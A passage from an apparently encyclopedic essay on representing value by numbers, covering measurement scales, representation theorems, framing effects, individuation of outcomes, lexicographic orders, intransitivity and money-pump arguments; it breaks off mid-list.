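# Representing the value of states, patterns and actions by numbers

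## What it means to represent value by numbers

Philosophers, economists and psychologists often use numbers to express how good or desirable things are. A *value function* assigns a real number to each item in a collection, called the function's *domain*, with larger numbers for better items. The items may be states of the world, political systems, gambles or actions. The numbers have to be derived from comparisons, which are judgements that one item is at least as good as another, because no instrument measures an item's value directly.

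A small example comes from Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955), in *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value, I*. The domain holds three forms of government: timocracy (in Plato's sense, rule by those who love honour), oligarchy and democracy. Suppose somebody puts democracy first, oligarchy second and timocracy last. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this ranking, and so do 100, 7 and −2. In general, a function *u* represents a ranking if, for any two items *a* and *b* in the domain,

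*u*(*a*) ≥ *u*(*b*) exactly when *a* is at least as good as *b*.

This is the *representation condition*. "Exactly when" combines two requirements, and both are needed. The first is that if one item is at least as good as another, its number is at least as high. A function that gave all three governments the number 5 would meet this requirement but lose the ranking. The second is the converse, that if one item's number is at least as high as another's, the item is at least as good. This rules out the constant function, because 5 ≥ 5 would require timocracy to be at least as good as democracy, and by assumption it is not. "Better" and "equally good" can both be defined from "at least as good". One item is better than another when it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold. Two items are equally good when each is at least as good as the other, and they then get the same number.

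Finding such numbers for a short list without ties is easy. Rizza (2025) describes a method in *Measurement theory in the context of scientific enquiry*. The first item gets any positive number, say 1. The next item gets that number plus a half if it ranks higher, or half that number if it ranks lower. Later items are numbered the same way, except that an item that falls between two others gets the average of their numbers. Starting with oligarchy at 1, democracy gets 1.5 and timocracy 0.5. Starting with democracy at 1 instead, oligarchy gets 0.5 and timocracy 0.25. Both results represent the ranking, but the two gaps are equal in the first, while in the second the top gap is twice the bottom one. This difference comes only from the order in which the items were numbered.

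### Betterness and preference

"At least as good as" can stand for two different relations. *Betterness* holds between items regardless of what anyone thinks of them. *Preference* belongs to an agent, and people sometimes prefer the worse thing. When a value function represents a preference, decision theorists call it a *utility function*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) treats preference as a judgement that one option is more desirable or more worth choosing than another. It reports that most philosophers do the same, whereas many economists have identified preference with choice behaviour or the disposition to choose.

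The mathematics is the same in every case, because the proofs use only the structure of the ranking. Davidson and colleagues point out that their axioms for a rational ranking of economic systems by preference also fit automobiles ranked by "more expensive than", pains by "more painful than" and mountains by "higher than". The justification for the axioms differs between cases. Someone arguing that betterness must be transitive may rely on the meaning of the word "better", but someone arguing that a person's preferences ought to be transitive has to explain what goes wrong when they are not.

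### Scales

The numbers 3, 2, 1 and 100, 7, −2 represent the same ranking equally well, so the differences between the two sets can't be information about the governments. Scales can therefore be classified by which changes to their numbers lose no information. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out this classification in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), after a committee of the British Association had spent seven years failing to agree on whether sensation can be measured. One member held that a quantitative law of sensation was meaningless until somebody gave a meaning to adding sensations. Stevens replied that measurement comes in several forms, which differ in how far the numbers can be transformed and still serve their purpose.

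Length, the most familiar case, is measured on a *ratio scale*. Zero length is zero in any unit, so we convert between units only by multiplying by a constant, such as 2.54 to go from inches to centimetres. Multiplying leaves ratios unchanged, so a road twice as long as another in miles is also twice as long in yards.

Everyday temperature, by contrast, is measured on an *interval scale*, where the zero and the unit are both arbitrary but ratios of differences are meaningful. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and then adding 32, which moves the zero. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* points out that an object at 60 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as one at 30. In Fahrenheit, the same readings are 140 and 86. Ratios of differences, however, stay the same. A rise from 20 to 40 degrees Celsius is twice a rise from 10 to 20, and in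 Fahrenheit the two rises are 36 and 18 degrees, so the first is still twice the second.

On an *ordinal scale*, only the order of the numbers matters. The Mohs scale numbers minerals from 1 for the softest to 10 for the hardest, but any other increasing sequence would work as well. The numbers for the three governments are also ordinal if they represent only a ranking.

| Scale | Changes allowed | What stays the same | Example |
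|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | order | hardness of minerals |
| Interval | multiply by a positive number, add a constant | order, ratios of differences | Celsius temperature |
| Ratio | multiply by a positive number | order, ratios of differences, ratios | length |

### Why the scale matters

Suppose an agent must choose between two gambles, each at even odds. The first yields an outcome numbered 2 or one numbered 4, and the second yields an outcome numbered 0 or one numbered 5. The average is 3 for the first gamble and 2.5 for the second. If the numbers are only ordinal, 10 can replace 5, because the four outcomes stay in the same order. The averages are then 3 and 5, so the second gamble comes out ahead even though nothing about the agent or the outcomes has changed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example to show that averages of ordinal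 utilities carry no information about which gamble is preferable. On an interval scale, the averages keep their order when the numbers are rescaled. Doubling each original number and adding 1, for example, gives averages of 7 and 6.

Davidson and colleagues imagine a congressman, Wright, whose bill for federal aid to schools contains a clause against racial discrimination. He thinks the bill has one chance in three of passing with the clause and is practically certain to pass without it. He likes the full bill best, the weakened bill next and defeat least. This ranking and the odds are not enough for him to decide. He also needs to know how the gap in value between the full bill and the weakened one compares with the gap between the weakened one and defeat. If the gaps are equal, he can assign 2, 1 and 0 to the three outcomes. If he then weighs the outcomes by their chances, the weakened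 bill is worth 1 and the gamble on the full bill two thirds, so he should drop the clause. By the same method, he should hold out for the full bill only when the first gap is more than twice the second. The choice of zero and unit does not affect this comparison, so an interval scale is enough.

Ordinary speech suggests that people think judgements of value contain information about the size of gaps. Soria-Ruiz (2021), in *Value and Scale*, considers the sentence "Volunteering is better than donating, but not much better". If "good" had a merely ordinal scale, all assignments of numbers that put volunteering above donating would be equally admissible, however large the gap, and "not much better" could be neither true nor false. This is a fair argument about what speakers mean, but it does not show how to measure the gap or compare it with the gap between two quite different things, and Wright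 needs that comparison.

### Two kinds of theorem, and a question they leave alone

Measurement theorists answer the mathematical questions with two kinds of theorem. A *representation theorem* shows that any ranking that meets certain axioms has a value function of a certain form. A *uniqueness theorem* shows how much one can change that function while it still represents the same ranking, which determines the type of scale. *Basic Measurement Theory* (Suppes and Zinnes, 1963) presents representation and uniqueness as the two fundamental problems of the subject.

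The simplest case is a ranking of finitely many items, which can be represented by a value function if and only if it is complete and transitive. Completeness means that, of any two items, at least one is at least as good as the other. Transitivity means that if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* at least as good as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*. Any two functions representing the ranking differ only by a change that keeps the order, so the function is "unique up to" such changes and the scale is ordinal. For the numbers to represent more than order, the ranking must contain more information. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, for example, obtained an interval scale by ranking lotteries, which yield each of several outcomes with a stated probability.

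The phrase "of a certain form" matters in the first definition. Suppes and Zinnes observe that any finite or countable system of objects and relations has the same structure as some numerical system, if one accepts bizarre relations among the numbers. Merely exhibiting such a numerical system is therefore no achievement. The interesting task is to match the ranking with relations people already know how to calculate with, such as "greater than or equal to" and addition.

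Showing that numbers of a given kind can represent a ranking does not show that the ranking, or the numbers, are right. The three governments have six possible rankings without ties and thirteen with ties allowed. All thirteen are complete and transitive, so each has a value function, including the one that puts timocracy at the top and democracy at the bottom. No theorem of this kind gives a reason to prefer any of them. Like Kant, Davidson and colleagues thought one could state purely formal conditions that rational valuing must meet, but unlike Kant they did not suggest that any particular evaluation follows from those conditions. They compared the theory to logic, which can show that a set of beliefs is inconsistent without showing which belief to give up. It is a separate question whether amounts of value exist for the numbers to measure, as realists about measurement hold that amounts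 of length do.

### A short history

People wanted to represent value by numbers before they had a theory of how to do it. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), Jeremy Bentham told the legislator to take the value of each pleasure and pain that an act produces, counting its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness. The legislator should then add up the pleasures and the pains for one person and strike a balance, repeat this for everyone affected, and add up the results. Bentham did not expect anyone to follow this procedure strictly before every moral judgement, but he thought actual deliberation should approach it. His chapter on measuring pleasure and pain explains fully how to add the numbers but not how to obtain them. Adding them requires a common unit for different pleasures and different people, which a ranking does not provide.

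Economists later stopped relying on a unit. In the usual account, the founders of marginal utility theory in the 1870s treated utility as measurable on what is now called an interval scale ("cardinal" utility), and around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto began a shift to using only order, which John Hicks completed in 1939. In *Were Jevons, Menger and Walras Really Cardinalists?*, the historian of economics Ivan Moscati disputes this account of the founders. He argues that the three took measurement to mean finding a ratio to a unit and were not trying to rank differences. Another of his papers, *How Cardinal Utility Entered Economic Analysis during the Ordinal Revolution*, traces the interval-scale notion to a discussion Pareto started about whether people can rank transitions from one combination of goods to another. If Moscati is right, the modern idea of cardinal utility developed within the ordinal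 movement.

In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey gave differences in value a definite meaning by proposing to measure them through preferences between gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern supplied their axioms in 1944. Moscati's *Measuring Utility* recounts how the debate over what their utility numbers measured led economists in the 1950s to see measurement as assigning numbers to things so that relations among the numbers match relations among the things.

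Davidson and his co-authors brought these ideas into philosophy in a 1955 paper, when many philosophers still held that preference and pleasure could only be ranked. One of them, Philip Wheelwright, had asked what it could mean for the pleasure of reading to be twice, and not three times, as intense as the pleasure of a walk. Davidson and his colleagues replied that moving the zero meridian from Greenwich to Palomar changes the ratio between the two places' longitudes from zero to infinity, yet nobody concludes that longitude can't be measured. The example shows that measurement doesn't require meaningful ratios. It does not by itself provide an interval scale for value, so they used von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries to obtain one.

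Putting numbers on value has since become a task with several distinct steps:

1. Choose what gets a number.
2. Check that the ranking of those items allows numbers at all.
3. Give differences and sums of the numbers a meaning.
4. Extend the assignment to patterns across people or times, and to actions.
5. Elicit the numbers from somebody's judgements.
6. Compute the remaining numbers, and revise them when the descriptions of the items change.
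7. Judge what the result has established and which choices of number it leaves open.

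## Choosing what the numbers are assigned to

Someone who ranks democracy above oligarchy may be thinking of a rich democracy at peace, and might rank a poor one at war much lower. The number therefore has to be assigned to something more definite than "democracy". The main candidates are complete worlds, propositions, lotteries, acts, concrete things and sentences.

A *possible world* is a complete way things could be. It specifies everything, from the form of government to the number of sparrows, so it leaves out nothing that matters. But nobody can describe a whole world, let alone compare two. Assigning numbers to worlds also doesn't yet give a number for democracy, which exists in very many worlds, some good and some terrible.

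A *proposition* is what a "that" clause expresses, for example that the country is a democracy. Decision theorists usually model it as the set of worlds in which it is true. Value theorists tend to speak of *states of affairs*, which Perrine, in *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, identifies with propositions. Propositions come at every level of detail, which suits ordinary thinking, but they overlap. Perrine imagines a whole made up of three states of affairs, A, B and C, where A is worth 10 and B and C are worth nothing. The combinations A-and-B and A-and-C are also parts of the whole, and each is plausibly worth 10 because it contains A. Adding up all the parts gives 30, which counts A three times. Perrine therefore counts only states of *basic* value, meaning states whose value isn't explained by the value of any other state.

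Real options, unlike lotteries, seldom have stated probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. Even with good weather statistics for the region, she has to judge how far they apply to this mountain today.

In his 1954 theory, the statistician Leonard Savage started from a ranking of acts, so he didn't have to take probabilities as given. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to each *state*, meaning a way things might be that the agent can't control. For example, going for a stroll without an umbrella yields a miserable wet stroll if it rains and a very comfortable one if it doesn't. But Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all such functions, including ones nobody could perform, such as the "constant act" that yields a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

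### States of affairs or concrete things

Concrete things, such as dresses and forests, are a more disputed choice. The dispute is about *final value*, the value something has for its own sake. Perrine allows that objects may have final value, but only because of the value of states of affairs about them. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen take the opposite view in *A Distinction in Value*. One of their examples is a dress that people value because it belonged to Princess Diana, which is a fact about its history rather than its cloth.

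One objection is that the dress is only a means of feeling connected with Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen answer by comparing the dress with a wilderness that people value for being untouched by humans. The wilderness would keep its value for us even if we could never go there, so its value can't lie in our contact with it.

Their opponents can grant this and still hold that the value belongs to a state of affairs, that the wilderness exists. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this gets the explanation backwards. If the existence of the wilderness is valuable, that is because the wilderness is. They also ask which state of affairs is supposed to have the value in the case of the dress. It might be that the dress exists, or that it continues to exist given that it already does, or it might only be bad if somebody wilfully destroyed it. A person can think the dress deserves care without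 thinking that the world is better for containing it.

Much of the case for states of affairs depends on a link between value and preference. To prefer an apple to an orange is to prefer having or eating the apple, and having an apple is a state of affairs. If being valuable means being a fitting object of preference, only states of affairs can be valuable. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen reply that preference is only one fitting response to value. People also cherish, protect and admire objects themselves. In Rabinowicz's example, someone who says that Bartók's fourth quartet is better than his third isn't expressing a preference for the fourth to exist or be played.

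This seems right about quartets, and the representation condition doesn't exclude them, since one can rank quartets and number the ranking. But the numbers won't help much with a decision, because people choose between playing a quartet, preserving the score and letting it be forgotten, and these are states of affairs. Ranking states of affairs doesn't settle the philosophical dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) points out that consequentialists, who think one ought to do whatever would have the best results, need to know which state of affairs would be best. They can still hold that a state of affairs is good because of the valuable things in it, such as pleasure.

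### Things and descriptions of things

Wording makes no difference to a function on worlds or propositions. In the set-of-worlds model, two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds express the same proposition, so they get the same number. A function on sentences can give them different numbers, because they are different strings of words.

People's choices often depend on the wording. Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), asked people to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people. One group chose between two programmes:

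- Programme A would save 200 people.
- Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one.

A second group had the same cover story but different descriptions:

- Under programme C, 400 people would die.
- Under programme D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would.

A has the same results as C, and B the same as D. Yet about 70% of the first group chose A, and only about 20% of the second group chose C. Each respondent saw only one version, assigned at random, so the groups should have been similar. The 50-point gap implies that at least half of the respondents would have chosen differently under the other wording. No function on worlds can represent both a preference for A over B and a preference for D over C.

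David Mandel objected that the two wordings aren't equivalent. "200 people will be saved" could mean that *at least* 200 will be, which would make A better than C. Joe and Leif tested this objection in *Exactly* (2013), on the research blog Data Colada, and found that the effect survived precise wording. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014), which retested 13 psychological findings on 6,344 participants in 36 samples, also reproduced the effect, but at a smaller size. Gaines (2025), in *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, reports that this size was likely 53% to 67% of the original.

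Gaines failed to reproduce the effect in autumn 2020, when he put a version about Covid restrictions to 1,000 Americans. The gap between the "saved" and "deaths" wordings was about 5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. But besides changing the disease, he had described the "saved" option as saving 200 "of those 600 people", which made the arithmetic easier to see. He compared his result with 11 other estimates from 2020, most of which were at least as large as the replication project's and none as large as the original. The effect seems to be real, but nobody has worked out exactly when it occurs.

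Few people would defend the reversal once they noticed it. Gaines cites Kahneman's recollection that Tversky got the same result from public-health officials, who fell into "embarrassed silence" when confronted with the inconsistency. That is a good reason to assign numbers to outcomes when the numbers are meant to express how good the outcomes are. Numbers meant to predict what people will choose must also depend on the wording.

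*From outcome-based to language-based preferences* (Capraro, Halpern and Perc, 2022) argues that utility depends on language as well as payoffs. In one of the experiments it reviews, a person divides money among three people, either equally or in a way that gives a larger total. People chose the larger total more often when the experimenters labelled it "more generous", and the equal division more often when they labelled it "more fair", although the payoffs were the same. But payoffs alone may be an incomplete description of the outcome. The labels may have drawn attention to a moral norm, and whether one has treated people unfairly is arguably part of the outcome.

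### Acts written as sentences

In *Language-based Decisions*, Bjorndahl and Halpern (2021) built a decision theory on descriptions. In Savage's theory, acts can be described only in terms of states and outcomes that the theorist supplies, but the agent may think in quite different terms. Bjorndahl and Halpern start with the agent's ranking of described acts and construct the states and outcomes as part of their theorem.

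The language has a finite stock of basic sentences, which can be combined using "and", "or" and "not". Suppose there are two, "the minimum wage is $15" and "shops close". Each may be true or false, so there are four complete descriptions of a situation. Acts take two forms. The act do(*φ*) means somehow making the sentence *φ* true. The act "if *ψ* then do(*φ*)" means doing so if *ψ* holds and otherwise doing nothing. A policy-maker deciding whether to raise the minimum wage compares do(the minimum wage is $15) with do(true), which amounts to doing nothing because "true" is true anyway.

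The act do(*φ*) is vague, because raising the wage might or might not close shops. Bjorndahl and Halpern fill in the details with a *selection function*, which the philosopher Robert Stalnaker introduced to interpret sentences about what would have happened if things had been different. Given a starting state and a sentence *φ*, the function returns one state in which *φ* is true, intuitively the one closest to the starting state.

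They recover this function from the agent's preferences. Suppose the shops are open and the wage has not yet been raised. If the policy-maker is indifferent between raising the wage and raising it with the shops staying open, she treats the first act as if it were the second. The state with a raised wage and open shops then counts as at least as close to the present state as the one with a raised wage and closed shops. If she would be equally happy with either state, the test can't show which is closer, and the theorist may choose either.

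Different selection functions can produce different choices from the same values. Suppose two policy-makers both assign 10 to a $15 wage with open shops, 6 to the present situation and 2 to a $15 wage with closed shops. The one who expects the shops to stay open ranks raising the wage (10) above doing nothing (6), while the one who expects them to close ranks raising it (2) below doing nothing.

The theorem assumes that the ranking of acts is complete and satisfies four axioms:

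- *Cancellation.* Take two equally long lists of acts that contain the same instructions, counting repetitions, in every complete situation. If each act on the first list except the last is at least as good as its counterpart on the second, then the last act on the second list is at least as good as the last on the first.
- *Centering.* Making *φ* true only where it already holds is exactly as good as doing nothing.
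- *Sufficiently specific conditions.* Given a complete description of the starting situation, doing something vague is as good as doing some more precise version of it.
- *Transitivity of closeness.* If one state is at least as close as a second, and the second at least as close as a third, the first is at least as close as the third.

Cancellation implies ordinary transitivity. If the first list is *a*, *b*, *c* and the second is *b*, *c*, *a*, the two lists contain the same acts. Cancellation then requires that if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* is at least as good as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*. The theorem also needs a rich set of acts, including one for bringing about each complete description and one for each "either this or that" pair.

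Under these assumptions there are a finite set of states, a selection function, a probability *π*(*ω*) for each state *ω* and a utility function *u* on states, such that one act is at least as good as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The expected utility of an act *α* is

∑ *π*(*ω*) · *u*(*α*(*ω*)),

where the sum runs over all states, and *α*(*ω*) is the state that results from doing *α* in *ω*.

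This is much weaker than it may appear, because the theorem doesn't determine what the agent believes. Each state in the construction includes a record of the situation before the act, so utilities can vary with the starting point. If we halve the probability of a starting situation and double the utilities of everything that can result from it, its contribution to the sum stays the same. The proof therefore works with any probabilities, as long as every situation has a probability above zero. Savage's axioms, by contrast, yield a unique probability function.

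Wording also matters less in the theory than its name suggests. If two sentences are logically equivalent, the axiom of sufficiently specific conditions makes the agent indifferent between bringing about one and the other. Bjorndahl and Halpern (2023) note in *Sequential Language-based Decisions* that cancellation has the same consequence in a later version for sequences of acts. They want to allow different reactions to a rule that every citizen must receive at least $15 an hour and a rule that every business owner must pay it, even if we can see that the two are equivalent. But the two rules can get different numbers only if they are separate basic sentences in the agent's language, with no logical connection. That might suit the disease problem, because getting from "200 saved" to "400 die" takes arithmetic as well as the logic of "and", "or" and "not".

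### How finely to describe outcomes

Describing the options in more detail can sometimes make preferences that look inconsistent consistent. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying home. No value function can represent these preferences, because home would need a higher number than Rome, Rome a higher one than mountaineering, and mountaineering a higher one than home.

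Maurice explains that staying home would make him look like a coward if he had turned down mountaineering, so he counts staying home as a different outcome depending on which trip he turned down. All three of his preferences can then be represented by assigning 4 to staying home after turning down Rome, 3 to Rome, 2 to mountaineering, and 1 to staying home after turning down mountaineering.

Unfortunately, anyone can use this defence. If we label each option with what the person turned down for it, each labelled option appears in only one of the person's choices between two things. No two choices then share an option, so they can't form a cycle or violate transitivity. A similar relabelling can remove the violation in Allais's paradox, a well-known pattern of choices between gambles that violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It treats winning nothing after refusing a sure prize as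 a different outcome from simply winning nothing.

Broome replies by restricting the relabelling. Under his *principle of individuation*, two outcomes are different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. An alternative rule allows any distinctions, but requires people to be indifferent between outcomes unless some difference between them justifies a preference. Under either rule, transitivity can again rule out some preferences. If the wish not to look like a coward justifies preferring one way of staying home to the other, Maurice's preferences are consistent. If it doesn't, they are irrational, and relabelling the outcomes can't make them rational.

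The restriction also gives sensible results for the experiments. "200 of 600 people are saved" and "400 of 600 people die" differ only in wording, so they count as one outcome. In an experiment by the economist John List, which Capraro and colleagues discuss, people who had $10 could give up to $5 to somebody who had $5, and about 70% gave something. When they could also take $1 from the other person, giving nothing became the most common choice, though only 20% took the dollar. Judged by payoffs alone, adding an option that most people didn't want made giving nothing more attractive. But giving nothing when you could have taken money is different from giving nothing when that is the meanest option, and the difference might well justify a preference.

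The drawback is that somebody has to judge which differences matter before the axioms can be used to show that anyone's preferences are inconsistent. Broome (1993) used this against moderate Humeans, who think that inconsistent preferences are irrational but that no preference is irrational by itself. *Can a Humean be moderate?* concludes that a moderate Humean "must either become extreme or cease to be a Humean", where an extreme Humean accepts any pattern of preferences.

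James Dreier tried to avoid this conclusion by asking whether Maurice would rather stay home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. If so, Dreier thinks, Maurice cares about the context, and his cycle is harmless. But nobody could offer Maurice that choice, since he can't choose between home and the mountains when his only options are home and Rome. Mamou adds the case of Mauricette, who has the same cycle because she gets homesick in Rome if she knows she could have stayed home. Her reason concerns Rome, not the mountains, so she may fail Dreier's test while being just as reasonable as Maurice. Mamou concludes that decision theory assumes a description containing everything relevant to the agent, and that we need a separate theory to say what such a description contains.

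Broome's restriction is easier to accept for betterness than for preference. Anyone who ranks outcomes by how good they are already has to decide which features affect goodness. But if the restriction is applied to preference, the theorist has to tell Maurice which of his own concerns count.

### Dividing up the possibilities

Maurice can explain the distinction he draws, but people draw many distinctions out of habit. Aronowitz, in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that these habits are part of what a person values. Her main example is Masha, who grew up observing Jewish religious law and is now an atheist. Masha no longer thinks it matters whether she mixes meat and dairy, yet when she plans lunch she still asks herself "meat or dairy?" rather than "spicy or mild?", and the question affects what she eats. Aronowitz calls such a division of options and circumstances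 a *state space*. She thinks Masha still partly values her former way of life because its distinctions remain in her state space.

On the opposing view, a state space merely reflects values located elsewhere. Aronowitz grants that this could be true of an artificial agent designed to walk through mazes. The designer first sets rewards for escaping quickly, then works out which simplified map gives the best results for the least computation. The divisions people make have other sources. In one study she cites, people watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers, whose language tends to use a new verb when a moving person changes direction, were more likely than German speakers to mark a new event at the turn.

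That study supports the claim that people's divisions don't all come from their current values. It gives little support to the further claim that the divisions are values, since a habit of dividing up movement isn't a way of caring about anything. Masha's case is closer to what Aronowitz needs, but Aronowitz knows of no study testing whether former values persist in this way.

She also argues that the theory better explains how people can improve. Hamza always picks the option he thinks is best for birds. When he buys windows, he compares single with double panes and chooses double, which are slightly safer for birds on average. He knows that visibly coated windows are much safer still, but he never uses the distinction between coated and uncoated windows in planning. On the usual account, Hamza values birds and has divided up his options badly. Aronowitz says that if he does this consistently,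 he is ambivalent about birds, and that he could resolve the conflict by changing either his categories or his explicit values. The usual account seems more natural for a single purchase. It seems less natural if Hamza overlooks birds in every decision he makes, because caring about something surely involves noticing when it is at stake.

Aronowitz restricts her argument to agents with limited computing power. In Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns numbers to propositions, dividing the possibilities differently never changes the value of an act. Hamza has no such guarantee. He hasn't assigned a number to the coated windows, so comparing single with double panes won't lead him to them, however carefully he does it.

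## Checking whether a ranking can be turned into numbers

The test for finite domains, completeness and transitivity, also works for a *countable* domain, one whose items we can list as *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃ and so on, eventually reaching every item. Every ranking with a value function has both properties, because the relation "at least as large as" between real numbers has them. For larger domains, the ranking must also pass a third test.

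### Numbering a list

The proof for countable domains gives an explicit formula. Let

*u*(*x*) = ∑ 2⁻ⁿ,

where the sum runs over every *n* such that *x* is better than *x*ₙ. An item gets 1/2 for beating the first item on the list, 1/4 for beating the second, 1/8 for beating the third, and so on. The total never exceeds 1, even if the item beats infinitely many others. If we list the three governments as oligarchy, democracy, timocracy, then democracy gets 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8, oligarchy gets 1/8 and timocracy gets 0.

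To check the representation condition, suppose first that *x* is at least as good as *y*. By transitivity, *x* is better than everything *y* is better than, so every term in the sum for *y* also appears in the sum for *x*, and *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*). Now suppose that *x* is not at least as good as *y*. By completeness, *y* is better than *x*. So *y* is better than everything *x* is better than, and also better than *x* itself, which is in some place *k* on the list. The sum for *y* therefore contains an extra 2⁻ᵏ, and *u*(*x*) < *u*(*y*).

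A language with a finite alphabet has only countably many finite sentences, so by this result any complete and transitive ranking of them has a value function.

### When the real numbers run out

Suppose each item is a pair of real numbers, such as a society's levels of liberty and wealth. More liberty is always better, and wealth matters only when liberty is equal. Some philosophers think certain goods are so important that no amount of a lesser good outweighs them. This ranking is called *lexicographic* because it works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. It is complete and transitive, but no real-valued function represents it.

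To see why, suppose that some function *u* did. For every real number *a*, the pair (*a*, 1) is better than (*a*, 0), so there is a gap between *u*(*a*, 0) and *u*(*a*, 1). Gaps for different values of *a* can't overlap, because if *b* is greater than *a*, then (*b*, 0) is better than (*a*, 1), and the gap for *b* lies entirely above the gap for *a*. Every gap contains a fraction, because there is a fraction between any two real numbers. Each real number *a* would then have a fraction of its own, which is impossible because there are only countably many fractions and uncountably many real numbers.

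The problem is the size of the domain. If liberty and wealth take only fractions as values, the pairs form a countable set, and the formula above assigns each pair a number. We can also keep the full domain and represent the ranking by pairs of numbers instead of single numbers.

A complete and transitive ranking has a value function exactly when its domain contains a countable *order-dense* subset. In a form that allows for ties, this means that whenever *x* is better than *y*, the subset contains some *q* such that *x* is at least as good as *q* and *q* is at least as good as *y*. The economist Gérard Debreu found this condition in 1954, and *Asymmetry of Risk and Value of Information* (Belavkin, 2014) presents it as necessary and sufficient for an uncountable domain.

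A small change to the earlier formula shows that the condition is sufficient. If the subset is listed as *q*₁, *q*₂ and so on, the number for *x* is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every *q*ₙ that *x* is better than, plus the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over every *q*ₙ that *x* is at least as good as. If *x* is better than *y*, some *q*ₙ lies between them. If that *q*ₙ is better than *y*, then *x* is at least as good as *q*ₙ and *y* isn't. If *q*ₙ is only as good as *y*, then *x* is better than *q*ₙ and *y* isn't. Either way, *x* gets the higher number. The lexicographic ranking doesn't meet the condition because the subset would need a different item between (*a*, 0) and (*a*, 1) for every real number *a*, and a countable set has too few items.

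Debreu also gave conditions for a *continuous* value function, one that doesn't jump when the items change gradually. For bundles of finitely many goods, a complete, transitive and continuous ranking is enough. A ranking is continuous if items at least as good as *b* never converge on an item worse than *b*, and items no better than *b* never converge on an item better than *b*.

Ghosh, Khan and Uyanık (2022), in *Continuity Postulates and Solvability Axioms in Economic Theory and in Mathematical Psychology*, use three points to show how the lexicographic ranking fails here. The point (0, 1) is worse than (1/3, 0), and (1/2, 1) is better. If the first number rises steadily from 0 to 1/2 while the second stays at 1, the moving point is worse than (1/3, 0) until the first number reaches 1/3. At exactly 1/3 it is already better, because its second number is 1 rather than 0, so it is never equally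 good.

### Can betterness go round in a circle?

Some philosophers deny that betterness is transitive. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin do so using *spectrum arguments*, which run roughly as follows. A year of agony would be less bad than two years of very slightly milder pain, which would be less bad than four years of pain slightly milder still. If we keep doubling the length and making the pain a little milder, we eventually reach an itch that lasts for an immense period. By transitivity, the itch is worse than the year of agony. Rachels and Temkin think it isn't, so they reject transitivity.

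As with Maurice's cycle, no value function fits all of these judgements, so anyone who wants numbers has to reject one of the comparisons. One option is to accept that the itch is worse, which follows if badness is intensity times duration. If intensity falls from 100 to 2 in steps of 1 while the duration doubles each time, the product rises at every step, from 100 to 2⁹⁹. The other option is to say that at some step a slight drop in intensity matters more than a doubling of the duration. People take the argument seriously because both options are hard to accept.

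Temkin explains the intransitivity by saying that different features can matter in different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three cars. Speed may be the most salient difference between the first and the second, safety between the second and the third, and beauty between the first and the third. There is then no reason to expect the three verdicts to form a consistent ranking.

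Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of "better", as it is of "taller". The goodness of a fully described car can't depend on which car it is compared with. If the comparison changes something that matters, that change belongs in the description, as with Maurice's fear of looking like a coward. This is a good reason to expect betterness to be transitive, but it doesn't show which judgement about pain is mistaken. Someone who finds all the judgements compelling could drop the word "better" and say that there is most reason to choose the second pain over the third, the third over the fourth, and so on, and the puzzle would return.

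### A money pump in steps

Broome's reply helps with preferences only if we assume that preferring something means judging it better. The usual complaint about cyclic preferences is that they make the agent pay for nothing. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes someone choosing between coffee with one, two or three lumps of sugar. When two cups differ by one lump, she can't taste the difference and prefers the one with less sugar. When they differ by two lumps, she can taste the difference and prefers the sweeter one. So she prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

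In the traditional argument, she starts with one lump and swaps it for three, then swaps three for two, and finally pays a little to swap two for one. She is back where she started, with less money. But if she knows all the offers in advance, she can see that she would accept the last trade, so accepting the second would leave her with one lump and less money. She likes three lumps better than that, so she stops after the first trade and pays nothing.

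Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. She again starts with one lump and knows what is coming:

1. She can pay a penny to keep her one lump, and the offers end.
2. If she refuses, she can swap it for two lumps, and the offers end.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap it for three lumps.

She reasons backwards. At the third offer she would take three lumps, since she prefers them to one. The second offer therefore amounts to a choice between two lumps and three, and she would take two. So the first offer amounts to a choice between one lump minus a penny and two lumps. She prefers one lump to two by more than a penny, so she pays, even though she could have kept the one lump for free by refusing every offer.

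An older worry about arguments of this kind is that they rely on the agent trusting herself to act rationally even after she has done something irrational. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, point out that the worry doesn't arise when each choice recommended by backward reasoning ends the problem, as it does here. The argument still needs several assumptions:

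- *Backward reasoning.* She predicts her later choices and takes them into account, at least at points she can reach without acting irrationally.
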